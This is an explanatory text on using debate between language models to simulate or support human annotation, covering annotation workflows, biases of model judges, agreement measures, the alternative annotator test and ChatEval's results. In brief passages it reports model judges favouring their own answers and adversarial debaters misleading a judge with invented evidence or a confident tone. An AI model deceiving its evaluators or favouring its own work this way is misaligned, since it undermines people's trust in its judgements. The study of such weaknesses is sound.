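# Using debate between language models to simulate or support human evaluation and annotation

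## Human annotation, model judges and the two kinds of debate

Annotation means assigning labels or scores to items, such as texts, images or pairs of answers, under written guidelines. Developers use these labels to train and test machine-learning systems, and linguists and social scientists use them as data. People used to do nearly all of this work, but language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share. One way to try to improve the models' judgements is debate, in which several models exchange arguments about an item before anyone settles on its label. The word "debate" covers two procedures with different histories. Researchers use both procedures either to replace human labels with the outcome of the debate or to show a person the arguments before that person decides.

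### What annotators do

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched a collection of human preference data for disagreements. In one example from that collection, a user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose that three people rate the pair. Two prefer the short answer because nobody can say much more without knowing the recipient, while the third prefers the long one because it gives the user something to go on.

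Before they start, the raters need an annotation scheme, which sets the available labels (here "first answer", "second answer" and perhaps "tie"), and guidelines, which explain when each label applies. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) draws this distinction and recommends pilot rounds to find the gaps in both. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes such a round. At least two experts independently label the same sample, perhaps 40 or 50 articles, then measure their agreement, discuss the cases where they differ, rewrite the unclear definitions and label again. Two rounds are usually enough. For the necklace pair, a pilot would probably have shown that the guidelines needed a rule on whether brevity counts as a virtue.

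The main round then collects several labels per item. In the workflow for expert labels set out in *Thomson* (2026), annotators label items independently before any discussion and later reconcile only selected items. This order matters because once one rater has heard another's opinion, their two ratings may provide little more evidence about the item than a single rating would.

When the labels differ, a project usually still needs a single one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, under which the short answer wins the necklace pair, two to one. Some projects require more than a bare majority, discard items without a majority, or weight each vote by an estimate of the annotator's reliability. Another method is discussion, in which the raters exchange reasons and may change their minds. This can work well, though *Judgment Sieve* (2023) cautions that success depends on the task and on who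 takes part. A third method is to use an adjudicator. For *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logical quality of long research reports, three people labelled each item, and a domain expert chose the label when all three differed or the text was truly ambiguous. Klie and colleagues examined how published datasets handle disagreement. Among the datasets where this step applied, 34% used a majority vote and 14% used manual curation, while 46% had no usable description of the method.

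This process produces the reference label, the human label against which others are checked. How well it serves that purpose depends on why the annotators disagreed. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate noise, such as a lapse of attention or an unclear instruction, from signal, where people differ because the task calls on their own beliefs and experience. If the task is to count how often a name occurs in a document, there is one right answer and a dissenting label is a mistake. Judging whether a remark is sexist, however, draws on the annotator's beliefs and experience. Stricter guidelines can force agreement even on such questions, but they can make the labels less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project on television violence whose strict coding rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as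 the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Disagreements between raters of chatbot answers are mostly signal. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified question played a part in over 75% of the disagreements. The task format also has an influence. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people score answers one at a time and also choose between them in pairs. The items that divided the raters in one format were mostly different from those that divided them in the other. So the third rater of the necklace pair has made no error. The vote drops her preference, and its result, "short answer", summarizes the choices of three people rather than stating a fact about the two texts.

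### Model judges and their weaknesses

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models decide what "they" refers to, estimates that people need one to two hours per 100 examples, while a model needs seconds to minutes per item and can run around the clock. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) labeled German TikTok comments, paying about 8.3 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per label from the model GPT-5.2. Difficult work costs far more, and the annotators of *ReportLogic* received about $28 per item.

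How much a project saves by using models instead of human annotators depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a quarter of a cent per example for a model run on one's own hardware, but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what crowdworkers cost. Debate costs more because it takes several calls per item. If three models each answer once and revise twice, they make nine calls. These cost about a cent in total at a tenth of a cent per call, but more than three dollars at 36 cents per call, which is enough to hire people instead. The longer prompts needed to carry every model's arguments add to the cost.

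A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or labels items in place of a person. The usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which also described three weaknesses that researchers have studied since.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge may choose the long necklace answer when it comes first, but the short one when the order is swapped. Zheng and colleagues proposed asking twice, once in each order, and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins both times. The size of the bias now varies widely between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, showing each pair in both orders so that an unbiased judge would give each slot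 half of the wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from an even split by 0.2 percentage points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. Repeating the question in the same order does not reveal the bias, because a judge that always picks the first slot will choose the same answer each time.

Verbosity bias, a preference for long answers, would favour the 356 words on necklaces whatever their merit. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by padding answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. More recently, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the five models it tested leaned towards the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. It therefore seems safer to check each judge for verbosity bias than to assume they all share it.

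Self-preference is the hardest of the three to measure. If the model that wrote the long necklace answer judges the pair and picks its own work, it may be biased, the answer may be better, or the model may miss the answer's fault for the same reason it made it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over an equally inferior one from another model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines whether judges also favour answers from their own model family, which raises the same difficulty of separating favouritism from quality.

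Human annotation projects use several annotators to guard against one person's quirks. Yu (2025), in the review *When AIs Judge AIs*, attributes the move from single model judges to groups to the same reasoning. A group helps less if its members share a bias, as models from the same family may. Letting the members talk to each other also risks a bandwagon effect, a pull towards whatever the majority appears to think, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists among the known faults of model judges.

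### Panel debate and adversarial debate

In a panel debate, several model judges see one another's judgements and reasons and may revise their own. The procedure is adapted from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to improve models' answers to arithmetic, chess and factual questions rather than to annotate data. Several copies of a model first answer the question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked for an updated answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the copies have usually converged. Du and colleagues noted that the wording of the prompt could make the models more or less likely to change their answers, and that they sometimes converged on a wrong answer.

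For the necklace pair, say three model judges receive the question, the two answers and the guidelines. Two might first choose the long answer and one the short. After reading what the others wrote, each keeps or changes its verdict. Nobody outside the panel decides. If the judges still disagree at the end, an aggregation rule, such as a vote or an average, turns their verdicts into one label. ChatEval, an early system of this kind for grading text, gave each judge a different persona, which is a role or viewpoint described in its prompt.

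Adversarial debate is older, and its purpose is to help people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Each debater's only goal is to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems the better choice because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each debater has an incentive to expose whatever the other leaves out. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie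 than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call empirical.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In the form now common, they argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). For the necklace pair, one model would have to argue for the long answer and another for the short one, regardless of what either would have said if simply asked. A judge who argued for neither side then reads both cases. The debate produces a transcript and the judge's verdict. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues before the judge for one assigned answer, whether or not it is correct.

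A panel works only if some of its members change their minds when given a better reason, whereas an advocate who changes position loses. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, the first debater forfeits if it abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii. The danger with a panel is conformity, since members may give way only because the others disagree with them. Advocates hold their ground even when they are wrong, and may mislead the judge with invented evidence or a confident tone.

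The shared name obscures many of these differences. Du and colleagues cited the 2018 proposal as the work most similar to their own, and many later papers call both procedures "multi-agent debate". *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes "multi-agent deliberation" as another name for the panel kind, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes its "judge-mediated debate" from round-robin discussion followed by a vote. Some systems mix the two. In CourtEval, which Yu describes, a grader gives a score, a critic attacks it, a defender answers the critic, and the grader then revises the score. This is closer to adversarial debate because the grader alone decides, although the grader gives its first score before hearing any arguments. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes another mixture, a collaborative debate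 in which the models supply what the others missed and keep the full record of their disagreements rather than erasing it by forcing a consensus.

### Simulation and support

In simulation, the debate's output replaces a human label, while in support, the debate helps a person decide. Either kind of debate can serve either use. A panel's final vote can go straight into a dataset, or an annotator can read the panel's reasons before choosing a label. The panel can also act as a filter, passing a case to a human annotator (escalation) whenever its members stay divided. An adversarial debate with a human judge is designed as support, but it becomes simulation if a model replaces the judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and checking it by showing the same debates to both the model and a human.

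A method can be good at supporting human raters and bad at simulating them, or the reverse. Support requires accuracy, which means matching the correct answer, while simulation requires fidelity, which means matching what particular people would have answered, errors included. Suppose that one of two chatbot answers contains a subtle arithmetic mistake, and two of three raters overlook it. A debate that uncovers the mistake is a great help to a fourth person rating the pair, but it fails to simulate the first three because its label differs from the one most of them gave.

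On matters of taste, a faithful simulation of human raters has to reproduce their disagreement, which debate may remove. The necklace raters split two to one, and a panel that debates its way to unanimity loses that split even if it reaches the majority's choice. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which built simulated annotators for research on training chatbots, added disagreement on purpose. It used 13 differently prompted judges and, for the training data, reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random, because human raters disagree with one another and are also inconsistent in their own judgments. Random reversals are useful for this kind of simulation but would be unwanted in a model meant to give advice.

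When debate is used to simulate human annotation, only the final label matters, even if nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Human annotators who use a debate for support have to read the arguments, learn from them and resist the bad ones, so a panel whose votes closely match human labels may still produce transcripts that help no one. These annotators also still have to be paid. When a model drafted the labels in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people still spent about three minutes checking each file. Reading a debate would add to that time, which is hard to justify for a question about necklaces but easier for a 50-page report at $28 an item.

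## How simulated judgements are compared with human ones

Researchers test whether a panel of models can stand in for human annotators by running it on items that people have already labelled and measuring how well the two sets of labels match. The result depends heavily on the measure, because two raters can agree on 84% of items even when chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement.

### Agreement on labels

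The simplest measure is raw accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. When neither set of labels is the reference, this share is called raw agreement. It does not account for how easy the labels are to match. For example, if human annotators accept 90 of 100 items, a program that accepts every item is 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

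κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. To calculate pₑ, the two raters' frequencies for each label are multiplied, and the products are added. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. For the program that accepts everything, pₑ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, which equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

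Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 items and agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. If each rater instead accepts 50 items and they still agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68.

| | Each accepts 90 | Each accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 82 | 42 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| They differ | 16 | 16 |
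| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In the skewed case, each rater rejects ten items, but they share only two, compared with the one expected from random labelling. If the labels are meant to find bad items, a kappa of 0.11 is a fair description, because each rater misses eight of the ten items the other rejects. It is also sensitive to small changes, since two more shared rejections with the same totals would triple it to 0.33.

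Much stronger skews occur in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which commercial recommendations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed. Over 96% of the failures in each group came at the first stage, so chance would give 93.0% agreement, and the observed 95.1% amounts to a kappa of only 0.29. This counts as "fair" agreement in Landis and Koch's 1977 table, but they based its bands on personal opinion. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Kappa was 0.91 for another measure in the same study that had well-spread values.

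*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For two labels, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, while AC1 uses an estimate that shrinks as the labels become more skewed (0.18 in the example above). Both avoid kappa's sudden drop, but they can be high even when two raters rarely identify the same bad items. It seems safer to report raw agreement beside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, preferably with the counts for each label.

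Raw agreement and kappa must also be calculated on the same items. For each of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, since the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the size of the gap to balanced labels, which they think raise chance agreement. Under the formula for kappa, balanced labels lower chance agreement, and with two equally common labels a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70.

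Fleiss' kappa extends the correction to any fixed number of ratings per item. If n raters label item i and nᵢⱼ of them choose label j, the share of rater pairs that agree on the item is

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Three raters split two to one on the necklace pair, so its Pᵢ is (4 + 1 − 3) / 6, or one third. The average of Pᵢ over all items is P̄. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings, and κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). If three raters unanimously accept two items, unanimously reject one, and accept a fourth by two to one, P̄ is 0.83, Pₑ is 0.56 and kappa is about 0.63. A related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, can also handle missing ratings and ordered scales.

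Fleiss' kappa measures how consistent a group's labels are, not whether they are right or resemble another group's. A panel that debates until it is unanimous on every item scores a perfect 1, as long as it uses more than one label, even if no human annotator would agree with it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, gave GPT-4 the same questions in four differently worded prompts. On items whose published labels were in dispute, kappa was 0.57 among the four sets of answers and 0.49 between two human experts who had not yet discussed the items.

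### Agreement on scores

Many annotation schemes ask for scores, for instance from 1 to 5 for the fluency of a text. In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, although weighted versions give credit for near misses. Researchers therefore often use rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters put the items. Spearman's coefficient, for n items without ties, is

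ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of items:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C is the number of pairs that the two raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1.

If people give four essays the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 because the order is the same. But each of the judge's scores is one point lower than the human score, so with a pass mark of 3 the judge fails an essay that people passed. Rank correlation is therefore enough for choosing the best of several essays, but not for applying a threshold. If the judge also swaps the two weakest essays, giving 2, 1, 3 and 4, Spearman's coefficient falls to 0.8 and Kendall's to 0.67. Ties are common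 on a five-point scale, and both formulas need a correction for them.

Root mean square error measures the distance between the scores themselves:

RMSE = √( Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² / n )

with mᵢ for the model's score and hᵢ for the human one. It is 1 for the judge who is always a point too low. Because of the squaring, a single error of four points counts as much as sixteen errors of one point. The sign of the errors disappears, so one cannot tell a harsh judge from an erratic one without also looking at the average difference. A low error does not require any insight, either. A judge who gives all four essays 3.5 has an RMSE of 1.12, hardly worse than the judge who ordered them perfectly.

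### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy of 0.7 or a kappa of 0.5 is not enough to decide whether a model may replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for testing whether the model would be as good a choice as one more human annotator. The procedure needs a sample of items that several people have labelled.

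1. Leave one annotator out.
2. For each item, work out how well the model matches the remaining annotators, and how well the left-out annotator matches them. For labels, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For ratings, it is the RMSE with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
3. Calculate M, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out annotator, and H, the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
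4. Subtract an allowance ε from H, because the model is cheaper, and use a paired t-test to check whether M is significantly greater than H − ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator. Several tests on overlapping data produce more false successes than one test would, so apply a correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false successes at 5% or less.
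6. Divide the number of annotators whom the model beat by the number of annotators. The model passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5. With three annotators, it has to beat two.

If M is 0.80 and H is 0.85, the annotator is slightly better, but with an ε of 0.1 the model only has to exceed 0.75, so it will pass on a large enough sample. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough within a margin the researcher chooses. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset at values above 0.3, and nearly none passed below 0.05. Researchers should choose ε before they see the results.

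If a model chooses the majority's short answer on the necklace pair, it wins the comparison with the dissenter. When she is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators, while she matches neither. The model ties with each of the other two. If it chooses the long answer, it ties with all three. With three annotators and two labels, a model can therefore lose only on items where all the annotators agreed.

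The test assumes that the items are a random sample of those the model will label later, that the remaining annotators together are a fair substitute for the correct answer, and that the same annotators have each labelled many of the items. At least three annotators are advisable, because with two there is no consensus to compare with. A t-test needs about 30 items, and 50 to 100 are usually enough, although an ε of 0.1 tends to require 100 to 150. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make their model look good by recruiting careless annotators, and they ask researchers to publish the agreement among the humans with the result.

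*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same annotators throughout, a condition that 11 of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet. The test repeatedly draws items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so the mixed group's alpha must stay reliably above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough. On one image dataset with known correct answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

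Both studies found that replacement works for some tasks but not others. The newer one tested 18 models as judges. They passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs when they had to reason step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. All the judges passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness. To test a debate, one would use the panel's final label in place of the model's. The panel could then be compared with a single judge by average advantage probability, which is the average of M over all annotators.

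### Limits of the human reference

All of these measures treat human labels as the standard, but those labels are sometimes wrong. Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets in which annotators had marked whether a text is consistent with its source. They had four language models label the items again, each with four prompts, and averaged the results. Two experts then examined the items on which this average differed from the published label, without seeing the average or the label. In one case, the dataset had marked the text "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee of 2016.

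Based on the experts' decisions, 6.2% of labels were wrong for paraphrases, 8.1% for fact verification, 16.9% for summaries and 21.2% for dialogue. A perfect judge would therefore score less than 79% on the published dialogue labels. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from 0.76 to 0.73 and from second to eighth place among nine models. It may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

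The size of GPT-4's gain should be read with some caution. The experts reviewed only labels that the models disputed, so any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the reference, and corrections could only move the labels towards the models' average. The two experts also co-wrote the study. Their kappa was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after, which suggests that many of the items were hard. Still, they worked blind, and even a 6% error rate is larger than many of the differences between judging methods.

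A single label also hides legitimate disagreement, as with the necklace pair. The alternative annotator test uses the individual labels but does not remove this problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label or, for ratings, the mean. A model can also pass the test against all annotators together but fail it within some groups. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four models that passed against the full pool. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

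What counts as a good score depends on how much people agree with each other. In the data of Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed despite matching the majority label only 39% of the time when naming the relation between two words, while GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority on 68% of comparisons. The word task had 16 possible labels, and pairs of people agreed on a third of the items, whereas the experts who rated MT-Bench agreed on two thirds. When agreement is very low, a pass means little. In simulations of the newer test, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, which rules out several of their own datasets on preferences for generated images, speech and video.

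### Comparing whole label distributions

If a simulation should also reproduce human disagreement, its evaluation has to compare the spread of human labels with the spread of model labels on each item. This requires labels from several people per item, such as the five in the ANT-A benchmark. The model labels can come from the members of a panel or from repeated answers by one model.

A simple distance is the total variation, where pₖ is the share of people who chose label k and qₖ the share of models:

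TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose three of five people accept an item and two reject it. A simulated panel that accepts it unanimously has a distance of ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 from the human answers. A panel in which two accept and three reject has a distance of 0.2, so it is closer to the human answers even though its majority vote is wrong and the unanimous panel's is right.

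Researchers also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

It gives 0.24 for the unanimous panel and 0.03 for the divided one. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ), is less suitable here because it becomes infinite whenever no model chooses a label that some person chose. After a debate that ends in consensus, this would happen on every item where people disagreed. For ratings, a measure that accounts for order is better, since if people answered 5, a panel that answers 4 is closer than one that answers 1.

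Five labels are a small sample. Even if exactly 60% of all annotators would accept an item, another group of five would split three to two in favour only about 35% of the time. The distances therefore need averaging over many items, and the distance between two groups of people is a reasonable lower limit for that average. Each item has to be compared separately before averaging, because overall acceptance rates can match when the disagreement doesn't. A panel that unanimously accepts 60 of 100 items and unanimously rejects the rest reproduces none of the disagreement among people who split 60 to 40 on every item, even though both have the same overall acceptance rate.

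Where there are no groups to test separately, Omar and colleagues offer a variant of their test that rejects a model if it makes the labels noticeably more consistent than people do. This would catch a panel whose debate had produced an artificial consensus. But the variant measures only the level of agreement, and they leave comparing whole distributions to future work.

### Accuracy, fidelity and fair baselines

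Debate can make a model judge more accurate while reducing its fidelity to human judgements. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no items with known answers, the human majority gets ten wrong. A single model judge makes the same mistake on eight of those ten and errs on two others, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity to the human majority is 96%. If a debate corrects six of the eight shared mistakes and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 96% but fidelity falls to 90%.

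Researchers who had only the human labels would record this as a loss of six points. To tell the two apart, they need both the annotators' labels and correct answers from another source, such as a calculation or a careful expert review. Questions of taste have no such answers, so researchers can measure only fidelity. The standard test of Omar and colleagues accepts a model that is more consistent than people, which suits projects meant to produce the best labels, while the stricter variant suits projects meant to simulate people.

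Whichever quantity a study measures, it also needs a baseline for the debate. The obvious choice is a single judge with the same model, guidelines and examples as the debaters. Examples alone can make a large difference. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, adding four human-labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on a dataset of summary ratings from 0 to 0.77. If only the debaters see such examples, any improvement over the single judge may come from the examples rather than the debate.

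A debate may beat a single judge only because it uses more computation, so it should also be compared with combining several judgements without debate. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine such judges is right 98% of the time. Real errors are far from independent, so the actual gain is smaller. Nahum and colleagues found that their averaged labels came closer to the expert labels as they added models and prompts. Omar and colleagues found that a vote over three prompts passed in 83 of the 201 pairings, compared with 71 for step-by-step reasoning alone. But Calderon and colleagues found that voting did no better than a single judge given examples.

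A debate therefore also has to beat a vote that uses the same amount of computation. If three models each answer and then revise twice, they make nine calls, but a vote with nine calls uses less computation because debaters also read one another's arguments. For example, if an item with its guidelines takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), each answer takes 300, and every model reads the three latest answers before each revision, the debate uses 17,100 tokens, enough for 13 independent votes. Comparing by price would give a somewhat different number, since providers usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text that it reads. Researchers should also record the vote among the debaters' first answers, which requires no extra model calls and separates the effect of the discussion from that of having three models.

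## How a panel of debating models produces a judgement

A researcher running a panel debate must decide what to tell each model, which statements each model sees, when to stop the discussion and how to turn the final statements into a label. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made simple choices on each point in *ChatEval*, and later systems have mostly changed one or two of these choices at a time.

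### ChatEval, followed through one item

One of ChatEval's test questions asks for the most effective ways to deal with stress. Two chatbots gave much the same advice. The first listed seven short tips, and the second listed eight with a little more explanation. The human label for the pair was a tie.

Each agent in the panel is a language model with its own prompt, built from a shared template. The template contains the question, both answers and a request to score each answer from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also includes an instruction to discuss the answers with the other referees, who have the same task, before making a final judgement. Only the agent's name, its persona and the record of the discussion so far vary.

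The five personas are General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. The Critic, for instance, has to question the others' judgements and offer an alternative when two answers seem equally good. Chan and colleagues modelled the personas on earlier work about judging summaries, and some of the wording is a poor fit for a question about stress. General Public is "looking for updates on the investigation", and News Author checks for consistency with an original article, but there is no article here.

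By default, the agents speak one by one in a fixed order, and each reads the earlier statements before replying. In the stress example, the agents are named Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice leans towards the second answer because it mentions extra techniques such as muscle relaxation and aromatherapy. Bob agrees, but adds that the first answer is more concise and asks whether that might make it more helpful. Carol rates the two as equal. In the second round, Alice and Carol keep their views, but Bob now finds it hard to call either answer better.

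ChatEval then takes a majority vote if the agents were choosing between answers, or an average if they were giving scores. The prompt does not require the agents to reach a consensus. The verdict on the stress question was a tie, which matched the human label. Chan and colleagues say the discussion ended in collective agreement, although Alice favoured the second answer in both rounds.

They also tried two other speaking orders. In simultaneous talk, all the agents write their statements for a round without seeing one another's, and then everyone receives the batch. This removes the advantage of speaking first. In the third version, another model summarises each batch, and the agents receive the summary instead of the full statements. This keeps the prompts short, but the other agents never see an argument that the summary omits.

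### The size of ChatEval's gains

The stress question is one of 80, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller chatbot. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote served as the reference label. All the agents in a panel ran on the same model, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo). In the main comparison, each panel had two agents that took two turns each. The baseline was a single agent with the same template but no persona or discussion.

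| Judge | Accuracy | Correct out of 80 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single agent | 53.8% | 43 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, panel | 60.0% | 48 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, single agent | 61.3% | 49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, panel | 63.8% | 51 | 0.40 |
| Individual human annotators | 68.8% to 76.3% | 55 to 61 | 0.50 to 0.62 |

GPT-4's gain is two questions and ChatGPT's is five. Suppose the ChatGPT panel changed only those five verdicts, all for the better. If each change were as likely to make a verdict worse as better, all five would still go the same way one time in 16. If the panel also improved some other verdicts and worsened others, the evidence is weaker still. The human figures are somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

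The second test used 60 conversations, each with six candidate replies that people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (use of the supplied facts). With GPT-4, debate raised the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose most for naturalness, from 0.532 to 0.630, but fell for groundedness, from 0.774 to 0.722. With ChatGPT, the average rose only slightly, from 0.544 to 0.552, with a gain for groundedness and losses for naturalness and coherence. Engagingness was the only quality for which the correlation rose with both models.

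Chan and colleagues also compare the GPT-4 panel with G-Eval, an earlier single-judge method, and report an average correlation 0.096 higher for the panel. The single agent with ChatEval's prompt was 0.070 above G-Eval, so the debate can account for only about a quarter of the difference.

Personas made a large difference on the 80 questions. Accuracy was 60.0% when the two ChatGPT agents had different personas, but 53.8% when both had the role "Annotator", the same as for a single agent. One likely reason is that two copies of a model with the same instructions and no randomness in their output have little to disagree about. But the experiment did not test a vote among different personas without discussion, so the improvement may come from the personas alone, although role descriptions can also distort an agent's scores.

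The remaining tests used ChatGPT on the same questions. With three agents, accuracy was 60% when they spoke one by one and 55% in both simultaneous versions, one question better than a single agent. Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four agents and declined with five. More rounds did not clearly improve accuracy, and Chan and colleagues think the growing length of the prompt may be the reason. These differences are small. The same setup, three agents speaking one by one for two rounds, scored 60% in the test of speaking orders and 62.5% in the test of panel sizes, a gap of two questions, which is as large as GPT-4's whole gain from debate.

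Several later studies kept the General Public and the Critic but changed how they interact. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), the General Public judges first, then the Critic reads that judgement and is encouraged by its prompt to give a different one. The General Public's judgement at the end of the debate becomes the verdict, without a vote. The study leaves out ChatEval's other roles because they tend to agree with each other, so they add little diversity and may weaken the Critic. As in adversarial debate, one agent is prompted to disagree, but here the General Public is both debater and judge.

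### MAJ-EVAL: personas from documents

A short label such as "Critic" doesn't specify what that person would care about, so the model has to infer it, and two research teams may write very different prompts for the same role. In *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a six-step procedure to derive the personas of their system, MAJ-EVAL, from documents about the people concerned.

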